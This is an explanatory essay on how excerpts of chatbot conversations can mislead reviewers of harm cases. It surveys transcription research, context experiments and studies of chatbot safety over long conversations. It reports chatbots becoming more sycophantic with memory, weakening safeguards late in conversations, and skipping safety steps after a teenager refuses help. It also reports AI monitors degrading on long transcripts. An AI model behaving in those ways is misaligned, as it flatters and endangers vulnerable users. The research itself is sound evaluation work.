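Civilian police employees write these records, and the ones Haworth met had no training in transcribing speech. When a suspect didn't answer, one might write "no audible reply" and another "defendant refuses to reply". The difference matters because courts there may hold a defendant's failure to mention something in the interview against them if they later rely on it. Haworth spoke to one small group of clerks and discusses only a few interviews in detail, so her study shows how such distortions arise but doesn't establish how common they are.

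In court, a police witness usually reads the interview record aloud, with the prosecutor reading the suspect's part. In one interview, Harold Shipman, a doctor accused of murdering 15 patients, was asked to explain why he had said "but". The witness who read this out at his trial skipped that word, and the passage made no sense until he read it again. If lawyers read chat logs to a jury, a warm or menacing tone from whoever reads the chatbot's messages could change how the jury understands them.

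No transcriber could have avoided all of these problems. In a 1979 paper on research into children's language, the linguist Elinor Ochs argued that transcribers always select what to write down, and that the selection reflects what the researcher is looking for. A typed chat has a great advantage here because nobody has to transcribe it.

The same problem can arise when a product condenses a conversation into memory notes. Suppose a chatbot asks, "Do you feel your brother is working against you?" and the user answers, "I guess, sometimes." If the note reads "User believes his brother is working against him," both the question and the doubt are lost, just as in a Dutch police statement. Months later, the model may take the note as fact, and so could a reviewer who reads it without the original exchange.

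### What carries over to chatbots

Conversation analysis developed from the study of talk between people, who can embarrass themselves, lose a friend or have to explain an odd answer. A chatbot has no such stake in the conversation. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) takes the idea that each turn makes certain next turns relevant and applies it to computing with language models. To account for the difference between people and chatbots, it uses "conversation" only to describe how the exchange is organized, without claiming that the machine understands or intends anything.

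An incident review can treat the user's next message as good evidence of how the user understood the chatbot. The chatbot's next message shows how the system responded to the user's words, but not whether it understood them as a person would. A reply such as "I understand how serious this is" may reassure the user, and that effect matters, but it doesn't prove that the model had recognized a danger.

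A user may treat the chatbot as a person, for example by apologizing for bothering it or asking whether it is angry. Such messages may help a reviewer judge how much weight the user gave the chatbot's advice.

Researchers have also begun to apply the idea of repair to chatbots. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot judge how reliable a conversation partner is from the correctness of isolated answers. It uses four-turn conversations to test whether language models point out that a question has no solution, whether they correct themselves when the user objects, and whether a misleading objection affects them. These questions are also useful in an incident review, because an excerpt that ends with a chatbot's sound advice won't show whether the chatbot dropped that advice as soon as the user protested.

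Turn-taking in a typical text chat is quite different from ordinary talk because the software decides who goes next. The user sends a message, and the chatbot replies and waits for another. Sacks and colleagues compared conversation with debates and meetings and found that turns grow longer when people fix the order in advance. Chatbot replies are often long too, which makes the user's next message weaker evidence of how the user took the reply. If a reply contains five suggestions and the user writes "ok", nobody can tell which of them the user accepted.

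Silence and timing are harder to recover. In conversation, people attribute a pause after a question to the person who should answer, and they may read doubt or anger into it. Suppose a chatbot asks, "Are you safe right now?" and the user replies, "yes". A screenshot may not show whether the answer came after five seconds or fifty minutes. Timestamps would show the length of the delay, but not whether the user was crying or making dinner.

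The end of a transcript can also mislead. Schegloff and Sacks showed that people close a conversation together, usually with a few signals such as "OK" before the goodbyes, and that someone who simply stops talking seems angry or rude. A chat with an AI can stop for an ordinary reason, such as the user's bus arriving. So the last message may not be a farewell, even if later events make it sound like one.

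### Where to stop adding context

No record includes all the context that could explain a message, but one incomplete record can be much better than another. The question explains the answer, an earlier message explains the question, and the user's childhood may explain that message. Linguists who work on police interviews accept that a transcript can't be perfect. *For the Record*, a later project that Haworth worked on, aims to reduce distortion instead.

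Conversation analysts also have a way to limit the search for relevant context. Schegloff and Sacks are wary of background facts about the speakers, even plausible ones, and use them only if they find evidence in the conversation that those facts mattered. For example, all their recordings were in American English, but they refused to assume that this was relevant to their findings.

In a chat log, this means following references from one message to another. The word "it" referred to a message forty turns earlier, so the reviewer reads that message. If it mentions "what happened at Christmas", the reviewer looks for that too. The search can stop when the disputed messages no longer depend on anything the reviewer hasn't read. Some references are easy to miss, so the reviewer may have to read the entire transcript to find them, even if the excerpt that others eventually see is short.

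The objection is much weaker for the chatbot's side of the conversation. Nobody can list everything a human speaker had in mind, but the text a model receives for each reply is finite. If the provider stored that text, a reviewer could read all of it, including any memory notes and hidden instructions.

The objection is strongest when the question is what caused the harm. A user may never have told the chatbot about losing a job or starting to drink again, and a reviewer cannot discover this by following the links between messages. That evidence has to come from outside the chat, for example from medical records or people who knew the user.

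## Experiments on people and models that judge partial records

Researchers show some people a real passage by itself and others the same passage with more of its context. They compare the two groups to measure how often the added context changes people's judgments.

### People who have half the story

People who know that a record is partial could allow for the missing part. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this, starting with students at San Jose State University. The students read about six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a store manager had him handcuffed for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. One group read both sides' arguments in every case. The other group read a neutral summary of each case and, in most cases, one side's arguments.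 All the students then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff.

Students who read only one side's arguments were told repeatedly that the 20 voters had seen more. The missing arguments were easy to guess, and neither side's arguments added any facts to the summary. Even so, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read both predicted 11.3.

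The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number averaged 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for those who had read both sides. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those who read only the plaintiff's arguments did worse. Brenner and colleagues suggest that a consistent story makes people more confident than two conflicting ones. The difference in confidence appeared again when 203 other students watched actors argue two of the cases on video. In that experiment, the gap between the predictions of those who heard only the plaintiff's side and those who heard only the defendant's grew to almost five votes.

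In the last experiment, half of 149 students first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the bias, cutting the gap from about seven votes to fewer than three. On average, they expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker, so people seem to go wrong mainly because they don't think about the other side until someone asks.

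The question would probably help less with a chat excerpt, because the missing parts of a chat are harder to guess than the arguments a drugstore's lawyer would make. If a user wrote "I'm finally going away for good," a reader couldn't guess from that line that the user had spent the past hour planning a move to Portugal. At most, the question could make the reader less certain.

Readers of a news story may not wonder what is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 American adults an article about a school that was running out of water and had to decide whether to merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and either the three arguments for merging or the three against.

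Among people who read the whole article, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against. Yet people with half the information rated its adequacy just as highly as people with all of it. They were also more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

Half of the people with one-sided articles then read the missing arguments. About a third of them changed their recommendation, and their confidence fell a little. The researchers had expected first impressions to be harder to change. The experiment gives only limited support to the Rule 106 drafters' fear that a correction later in a trial would come too late. Most people kept their first answer, but many would have given the same answer after reading the whole article. The correction also came within minutes,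 and nobody had a stake in the school, so the result may not apply to a jury that waits days for the other half of a conversation.

### Camera angle in confession videos

A complete recording can still show only part of the scene. In 1986, the psychologists Lassiter and Irvine showed 24 students a staged interrogation in which a woman accused of shoplifting denied it and eventually confessed. The students watched in three groups of eight: one saw mainly the suspect, one saw mainly the detective, and one saw both equally. Those who saw mainly the suspect thought the police had put little pressure on her, while those who saw mainly the detective saw the most coercion. People who only read a transcript judged the interrogation much as the detective-view group did.

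Groups of eight are very small, but later experiments found the same effect with other crimes, including burglary and drug trafficking, and with real police videos. According to *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006), which reports three further experiments, the angle also affects judgments of guilt, and the bias arises in how people perceive the video rather than in how they reason about it afterwards. That would help explain why the bias has been hard to remove. In one experiment, however, the angle changed how voluntary a confession seemed but not whether viewers believed it.

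An excerpt that shows mostly the user's messages may affect readers like a camera pointed at the suspect in a recorded interrogation, because they can't see what prompted the user's ideas. An excerpt with only the chatbot's replies may have the opposite effect. Nobody appears to have tested this with chats.

The camera experiments varied the angle but not how much of the interrogation people saw, so they cannot show how viewers would judge a confession without the questioning that led to it. The Dutch police statement that left out half an hour of steering illustrates the danger, but it comes from a case study that did not measure the effect on readers.

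### Online comments with and without the previous one

The best evidence on short written messages comes from research on toxic comments, which are rude or unreasonable enough that they may drive others out of a discussion. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked paid online workers to judge 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment, which can change how a reply reads. For example, "Great argument!" sounds friendly unless it answers someone who has just called another person "inherently stupid".

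The context changed the label of only 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic and four stopped being toxic.

Most of the comments were harmless with or without context, so that result doesn't show that context is unnecessary. Workers who saw the context called 16 comments toxic, and workers who didn't see it called nine of those harmless. Moderators who saw each comment alone would therefore have missed more than half of the toxic ones. The numbers are too small for the exact share to be reliable, and some labels may have changed only because different people judged the two versions.

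Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from the public Civil Comments collection. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of the comments, almost the same share as before. But the percentage of raters who found a comment toxic changed for 33.9% of them, usually falling when raters saw the previous comment. In one example, a commenter asked another whether he was revealing his "innate bigotry and racism". Of the raters who saw this comment alone, 70% called it toxic. No one who also saw the comment it answered did. That earlier comment accused a group of ruining the environment in their own country and coming to do the same in the commenter's.

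Many of the smaller changes may be noise, since about ten people had rated each comment alone but only five rated it in context.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found much larger changes. They collected 6,846 Reddit replies where either the reply or the comment before it contained a word from a list of hate terms. Raters labeled each reply as hate, neutral or counter-hate (challenging someone else's hate). Of the replies that raters labeled counter-hate when they could see the previous comment, only 26% got that label when raters saw the reply alone, while 55% were labeled neutral and 19% hate. One of these replies directed a crude insult at someone who had just called women "extremely stupid".

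The paper's abstract says that judgments changed for most comments, but its figures imply that about 40% changed, which is still far more than 5%.

Most of this disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their material. Random comments are mostly harmless, and context rarely makes a remark about an article's layout offensive. Yu and colleagues sampled from places where hostile language was common, so context could change many more labels. The studies' results are much closer if one counts only the toxic or hateful messages. Without context, raters missed nine of the 16 toxic comments on Wikipedia (56%) and about 43% of the hateful replies on Reddit.

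A whole chat history probably resembles the Wikipedia sample, because most of it may be about homework or dinner. The disputed reply in an incident review is more like the Reddit sample, since someone picked it because it looked bad. A judge could therefore be right to ask for the context of that reply, even if the company is right that context changes the assessment of few of its chatbot's messages.

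Averages also hide changes in opposite directions, so they can understate how much context affects judgments of individual messages. The share of Wikipedia comments judged toxic rose by only two percentage points when context was shown, from 4.4% to 6.4%, because some of the changes canceled out.

All three studies added only the previous comment. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a dataset in which trained annotators could read the whole Reddit thread up to the comment they were judging. They marked the context as critical for a third of the abusive comments. This figure is based on their own impressions rather than a comparison with people who saw the comments alone.

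### People who rate replies in a dialogue

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took replies from 40 conversations in which someone asked for a film recommendation. Online workers saw none, some or all of the conversation before each reply, then rated how relevant the reply was to the request and how useful it was to the person who asked.

Workers who saw no context gave more favorable ratings. If someone asks for a comedy and gets a horror film, a rater who sees only the recommendation has no reason to object. A chatbot's reply could also seem better in an excerpt. For example, "You should trust your instincts" sounds like good advice if the reader doesn't know what the user's instincts were.

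Seeing the whole conversation made raters agree more about relevance but less about usefulness. Siro and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for relevance rose from 0.53 with no context to 0.70 with all of it. Kappa for usefulness rose from 0.64 to 0.68 when raters saw some of the conversation, but fell to 0.56 when they saw everything. The people rating usefulness could also see the user's next message, which often showed directly whether the recommendation had helped. The rest of the conversation seems to have made that signal harder to interpret. This fits conversation analysts' view that the next turn is especially good evidence of how the listener understood the last one.

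The researchers also replaced the earlier conversation with either a short statement of what the user wanted or a summary written by an AI model. With either one, raters agreed more than they had with no context and spent less time than they had with the full conversation. In a dispute about harm, however, the two sides would probably argue over the summary. The film conversations were also easy to summarize, because each had about ten short messages and the user usually wanted the same thing throughout. Although the raters were judging a "system", people had written both sides of the conversations.

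### AI judges

Chat histories are often too long for people to label by hand, so researchers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model instructed to score or sort text. They can also use one to test the effect of context, because the same model can score a reply with and without the context, and the first score won't influence the second.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had three leading chatbots answer common questions about health and money. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular invented person. Health and finance professionals wrote the profiles of these people, whose problems ranged from few to several serious ones, such as debt, illness and isolation. When the judge used the profiles, the average score for the most vulnerable people fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"),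 while scores for the least vulnerable stayed the same or rose. The researchers did not check the judge's scores against a large set of human ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a similar test on real conversations. ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan gave the researchers their complete chat histories. In 5,657 of the health conversations, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, such as a chronic illness. An AI judge scored the replies with up to five turns of the conversation, and then again with a profile that another model had compiled from the earlier chats.

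With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. About a quarter of those that had seemed low-risk became high-risk, while fewer than a tenth of those that had seemed high-risk became low-risk. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy strength exercises, and the score dropped from 6 to 1 because the user had once had surgery on the small intestine. In another, it gave friendly advice on getting closer to a relative, and the score dropped from 7 to 1 because the relative had abused the user in childhood.

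Some of the increase may come from the judge's instructions. The second version told the judge to look for vulnerabilities and let it take off a point for very vulnerable users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore also compared the separate scores for how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how good the safeguards were. The scales for these scores had stayed the same, and all three scores moved toward greater risk. This suggests that the point deduction doesn't explain the whole increase, but the instructions about vulnerability may still have affected these scores, because the judge read them before scoring.

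The study also can't show that ChatGPT had the information when it replied, because the profile contained what the user had revealed in earlier chats, whether or not the product's memory had carried it into the new chat.

Context made the health advice and the film recommendations look worse, but many of the Civil Comments posts look better. Readers of an excerpt therefore can't correct for missing context just by always judging more leniently or always judging more harshly.

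Adding a few more turns of the same conversation may change a judge's labels less than adding facts from earlier chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. An AI judge labeled the user messages and sorted the chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice, emotional validation and agreement with a belief. For a fifth of the conversations, the researchers increased the number of earlier turns the judge could see from 4 to 8, 12 or 16. This changed about 10% of the labels for replies and fewer than 5% of those for user messages. The choice of judge mattered more. Gemini and Claude disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies even with identical instructions.

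A four-turn window is already longer than the three-message window that Moore and others used in their study of people harmed by chatbots. But even a sixteen-turn window would have missed the message about Mark's drinking, which came forty turns before "Yes, do it tonight". The experiment shows only that slightly longer windows make little difference to broad labels, so much earlier messages may still matter.

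AI judges also make errors that favor one side. Two of the researchers labeled 300 exchanges themselves, and the main AI judge recognized only about a third of the replies they had marked as pushback, a boundary or a referral to outside help. A count based on its labels would make a chatbot look less protective than it was. The judge also missed more than half of the replies in which the chatbot agreed with a user's belief, so the count could hide flattery as well.

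A judge that looks at each message separately may find nothing wrong. The dialogues in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a collection of tests about images, are an extreme case. A safety filter removed every dialogue that contained an openly unsafe message, so the danger appears only when one reads the messages together.

An AI judge that reads the full conversation can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models pairs of artificial conversations. In each pair, one conversation contained a single planted flaw, such as the chatbot contradicting its earlier answer or forgetting an instruction the user had given at the start. To get credit, a model had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed reply and name the type of flaw. Weaker models tended to name the same type of flaw again and again. An incident review could similarly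 require an AI judge to identify the reply it judged to be flawed and explain why, so that a person can check its reasoning.

### Fatigue and missed passages

People who are shown the whole record don't always read it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore the context completely, so the researchers went back to a single previous comment and asked a question about it to make sure that workers had read it. Siro and colleagues warn that raters tire when they have to keep track of a very long dialogue. Yu and colleagues showed only one comment because a full conversation can also influence raters' own stance on the subject.

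AI judges may lose information from the middle of a long conversation and judge it less accurately as a result, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025). In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), the performance of two of seven AI monitors fell by up to 39 percentage points as transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other five held steady or improved. Because models differ this much, anyone who uses an AI judge on a chat history of thousands of messages should test that model on records of similar length, for instance by planting a few known problems in the middle.

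Splitting the record into pieces avoids this problem, but the model then judges each piece without the context in the others. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divided chats from the gaming platform into blocks of 50 lines, partly so that the model would not overlook the middle. If line 51 answers a question in line 50, the model sees the answer without the question. Overlapping blocks would keep those two lines together, but would not supply the context for a reference to something from the previous week.

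### No test on real cases of harm

No experiment appears to have used excerpts from a real chatbot conversation that someone has linked to a death, a delusion or a crime. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study comes closest, because its conversations were real and the added context came from the users' own histories. But an AI model made the judgments, and the researchers didn't know what happened to the users afterwards. None of the other experiments examined whether a message contributed to someone's injury.

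To test directly how partial records affect judgment, researchers could ask survivors and families for complete chat histories and randomly assign readers to an excerpt, the transcript it came from or the whole history. The family's lawyer should choose some of the excerpts and the company's lawyer others. Each reader would then say whether the disputed reply was wrong, whether it probably contributed to the harm and how sure they were. Half of the readers should not know what happened to the user, because "I'm so tired" reads very differently to someone who knows that the user died. The study would also need histories of users who came to no harm, to show how often an alarming excerpt comes from a harmless conversation.

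Even this experiment could not show which readers were right about the cause, but it could show how much people's judgments differ when they read an excerpt instead of the whole record. Readers might need days to get through a single history, and spending that long reading about someone's despair would be hard on them.

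## Experiments on how chatbots behave in long conversations

Context changes both how people judge a reply and what a chatbot writes. Two users who type the same words can get very different answers if their earlier conversations differ.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI has seen far more of these conversations than any outside researcher and had little to gain from the admission, so the admission deserves weight. But the company published no figures, so readers could not tell how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken,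 or how often this happens.

### The same task in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest experiments on multi-turn conversations, tested 15 models on 600 tasks unrelated to mental health, such as writing code or solving school math problems. In one version, the model received the full instructions at once. In another, a second model played a user who revealed them piece by piece.

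In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours to have 60. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has to change its answer.

Every model did worse on every task when the instructions came in pieces, and average scores fell by 39%. The models scored almost as well as with the original instructions when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces doesn't explain the drop. Given one piece at a time, they tended to answer before they had all the information and then build on their mistakes. Repeating everything in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it had the full instructions from the start.

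An incident reviewer could easily repeat this mistake by summarizing what the user told the chatbot and asking the chatbot to respond to the summary. It might do much better than it did in the real conversation, because the summary leaves out the chatbot's earlier replies.

The models also became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and measured the gap between a model's good and bad runs. When the instructions came in pieces, the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. They tested two models with the randomness setting at its minimum, and a gap of about 30 points remained.

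These results are weak evidence about length, however, because scores fell as soon as the researchers split the instructions over two messages, and splitting them over eight made little further difference. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested length more directly and found that most kinds of preceding conversation did no harm or even helped. The exception was Qwen2.5, which became less accurate as misleading conversations grew longer, and less likely to indicate when it couldn't answer. The content of earlier messages may therefore matter more than their number.

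### Debates and long texts

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, had them debate or read about the subject, then asked the same questions again. They call the answers "stated beliefs", but they measured only what the models wrote and did, not whether the models have convictions.

After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its position on 54.7% of questions about moral dilemmas and risky requests, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 24.9%. Reading political texts of up to 80,000 words had a weaker effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

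The debate figures probably overstate how much an ordinary chat would change a model's answers, because the researchers picked risky requests on which the two models already disagreed. Not every change was for the worse. Claude often refused these requests, which made it more likely to persuade the other model that a request might be harmful.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which their actions implied a position, such as picking a restaurant after a discussion of veganism. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, the second model's stated positions changed early, but its actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking a chatbot whether it still opposes something is therefore a poor test of what it will help a user do.

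A reviewer may not be able to trace a change in a chatbot's behavior to a single message. In the reading experiment, the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, but this didn't consistently reduce the changes in behavior. They suspect that the overall framing of a text matters more than particular facts in it. The test covered only six sets of readings and two models, and it selected sentences by similarity of meaning, so it may have missed some that mattered.

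### Memory and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stored context makes it worse. For two weeks, 38 American college students used the study's chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" They had adapted these from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it never suggested that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's transcript, or with a memory profile (notes that a model had compiled from the transcript).

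| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with transcript | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

In three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the full transcript it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of the difference. Some models also became more sycophantic after conversations unrelated to the user, so knowing about the user can't fully explain the increase.

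Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial products directly. Their AI judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 81.5% of a sample of replies, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a reviewer who types a user's last question into a new account may get a franker answer than the user did.

### Early and late turns in simulated crises

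Researchers can't ethically test a possibly faulty chatbot on a suicidal person, so they usually have another model play the user. In Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues' *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the simulated users had problems such as depression, mania or psychosis. They held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and an AI judge scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

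The scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest in simulated mania and psychosis. But the simulated users had instructions to elicit unsafe replies, so the rise may reflect their persistence as well as the length of the conversation.

The rise was also an average of different patterns. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, while others got worse gradually or right after the first turn. In a fourth group, the replies became more concerning and then improved. An excerpt that ended too early would leave out the improvement.

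Weilnhammer and colleagues then replaced the first reply that had scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in the unchanged version, but only by about 0.4 points on average, and the difference lasted for the five turns they tested. Changing one reply may work better than deleting sentences from a text, as Geng and colleagues did, because it also changes what the user writes next. In an incident review, the first reply that went wrong may therefore deserve as much attention as the last one before the harm.

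GPT-5 seemed to become safer in later turns in a study by Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They based 2,160 scenarios on 18 reported cases of harm and wrote the user's messages in advance, with the crisis deepening in stages. An AI judge rated 76.4% of GPT-5's replies as improving the situation in the first stage and 93.0% in the fourth. Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play, stayed at about 26% through these stages and fell to 7.2% in a fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had.

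The later messages in this study were more explicit, so the user's need for help was easier to recognize. The simulated user's lines were fixed, so a bad reply couldn't make the user worse. The judge rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that this method can miss a gradual decline. The study is good evidence that GPT-5 handled obvious crises better than early signs, but not that long conversations made it safer.

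### One different reply from the user

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a single message. It ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. At certain points it copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other.

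Chatbots failed more often when the teenager pushed back against a limit than when the teenager accepted it. The failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points for mental health diagnoses, which the chatbots were not supposed to give, and by 9.7 points for medication advice. When the teenager declined outside help, the rate of failing to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot rose by 17.6 points. That increase shrank to 1.6 points when a system prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first.

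Mock and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that some models write before they reply. In 6% of cases, the model noted a risk in its reasoning but skipped or postponed a step that the study's safety criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. So a late reply may leave out a hotline because the teenager refused help many turns earlier. The refusal doesn't justify the omission, and the AI judge marked 68% of these replies as failures, but the fault seems different from failing to notice the danger.

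### Results for newer models

Newer models generally do better in these tests. Laban's team repeated their experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In the study of simulated crises by Weilnhammer and colleagues, newer versions scored better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok. In the sycophancy study, GPT 5.1 was the only model that did not become significantly more sycophantic with either transcripts or memory profiles.

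OpenAI has also reported progress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company put an updated GPT-5's reliability at over 95% in longer and more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of users at risk.

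The same announcement introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier chats that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk situations. They may help it recognize a danger that a user mentioned in another conversation. They are also another hidden input for reviewers to look for, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

Failures remain common among current models. Without the added system prompt, Mock and colleagues measured failure rates from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are high partly because failing a criterion in any version of a scenario counted as failing it overall.

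The evidence is weaker on whether models still behave worse late in a conversation than early on. Most published comparisons are between old and new models, not between early and late turns of the same conversation. A new model can be safer than an old one by the same amount at turn 5 and turn 200, which leaves the gap between those turns unchanged.

### Simulated users and artificial test conditions

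Simulated users don't behave quite like people. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated depression patients with human ones. The simulated patients had mostly moved on from describing their problem by about the third turn, while more than 40% of the human patients were still describing theirs throughout the first 16 turns. A chatbot that seems safe with a simulated patient who recovers quickly might do worse with a person who stays hopeless for weeks. But a simulated user told to provoke failures may make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is for most people.

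*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's success rate on customer service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers were worst at standing in for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

Clinicians have found many of the simulated conversations about mental health realistic, but a conversation can sound real without developing as a real one would. Mock and colleagues did not have any teenagers check the simulated teenagers' messages.

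Most tests also reach the model through the developer interface rather than the app people use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether this matters. They had research assistants paste a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand, then compared the results with the same scenarios run through the developer interface. The study used 56 conversations of 20 turns about delusions and conspiracy theories.

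GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the developer interface. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved somewhat worse in the app. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same developer version again two months later, the behavior had completely reversed. A test through the developer interface may therefore be a poor guide to what a user saw in the app, even if the model has the same name.

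### Judging a reply at turn 400

All of these simulated crises were much shorter than 400 turns. The students in the sycophancy study sent up to 277 messages, but their conversations were not simulated crises, and the researchers tested the models on separate questions afterwards.

Suppose a company responds to a complaint by showing that its model recommends a hotline in 99 of 100 tests, each consisting of a single question about suicide. The tests are useful evidence of how the product responds at the start of a conversation, but they don't show how it behaved at turn 400, after the user had turned down the hotline several times and the chatbot had agreed with weeks of hopeless messages.

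A more relevant test would give the same model version the text it received for the disputed reply, including any memory and system prompt. The reviewer would have to run the test many times because the same input can produce different replies, and even then a replay has limits. The reviewer would also need to know which model wrote the reply, since OpenAI announced a plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.

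A family's lawyer could make the opposite mistake by presenting one terrible reply from turn 400 as typical of the product. The reply proves what the chatbot wrote to that user, but someone may have picked it from thousands. Even if only one reply in a thousand were seriously wrong, a user who received 5,000 replies would get five such replies on average.

A reviewer deciding whether this reply was wrong or contributed to the harm has little need to know how rare such replies are. Their rarity matters more for deciding whether the product has a general fault. To estimate how the chatbot usually behaves at turn 400, a reviewer would need a random sample of replies from long conversations, which usually only the company can provide. The sample would have to include conversations with users who came to no harm.

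## Studies of full chat histories from people who were harmed

Researchers outside AI companies depend on users to donate their chat histories. The most willing donors are often people who feel that a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 such people. In a delusional spiral, troubling messages from the user and the chatbot reinforce each other over time.

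Many participants came from the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support group, and others through journalists. Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about how to travel faster than light. Another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Two participants supplied almost half of all the messages. The researchers averaged most of their rates across participants, which keeps those two from dominating the results.

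### How an AI judge labeled the messages

The team drew up 28 codes, which are labels such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient", and used an AI judge to apply them. The judge received each message with the three before it, quoted the words that supported its decision and gave a score from 0 to 10. A message counted as a match for a code if its score reached that code's cutoff.

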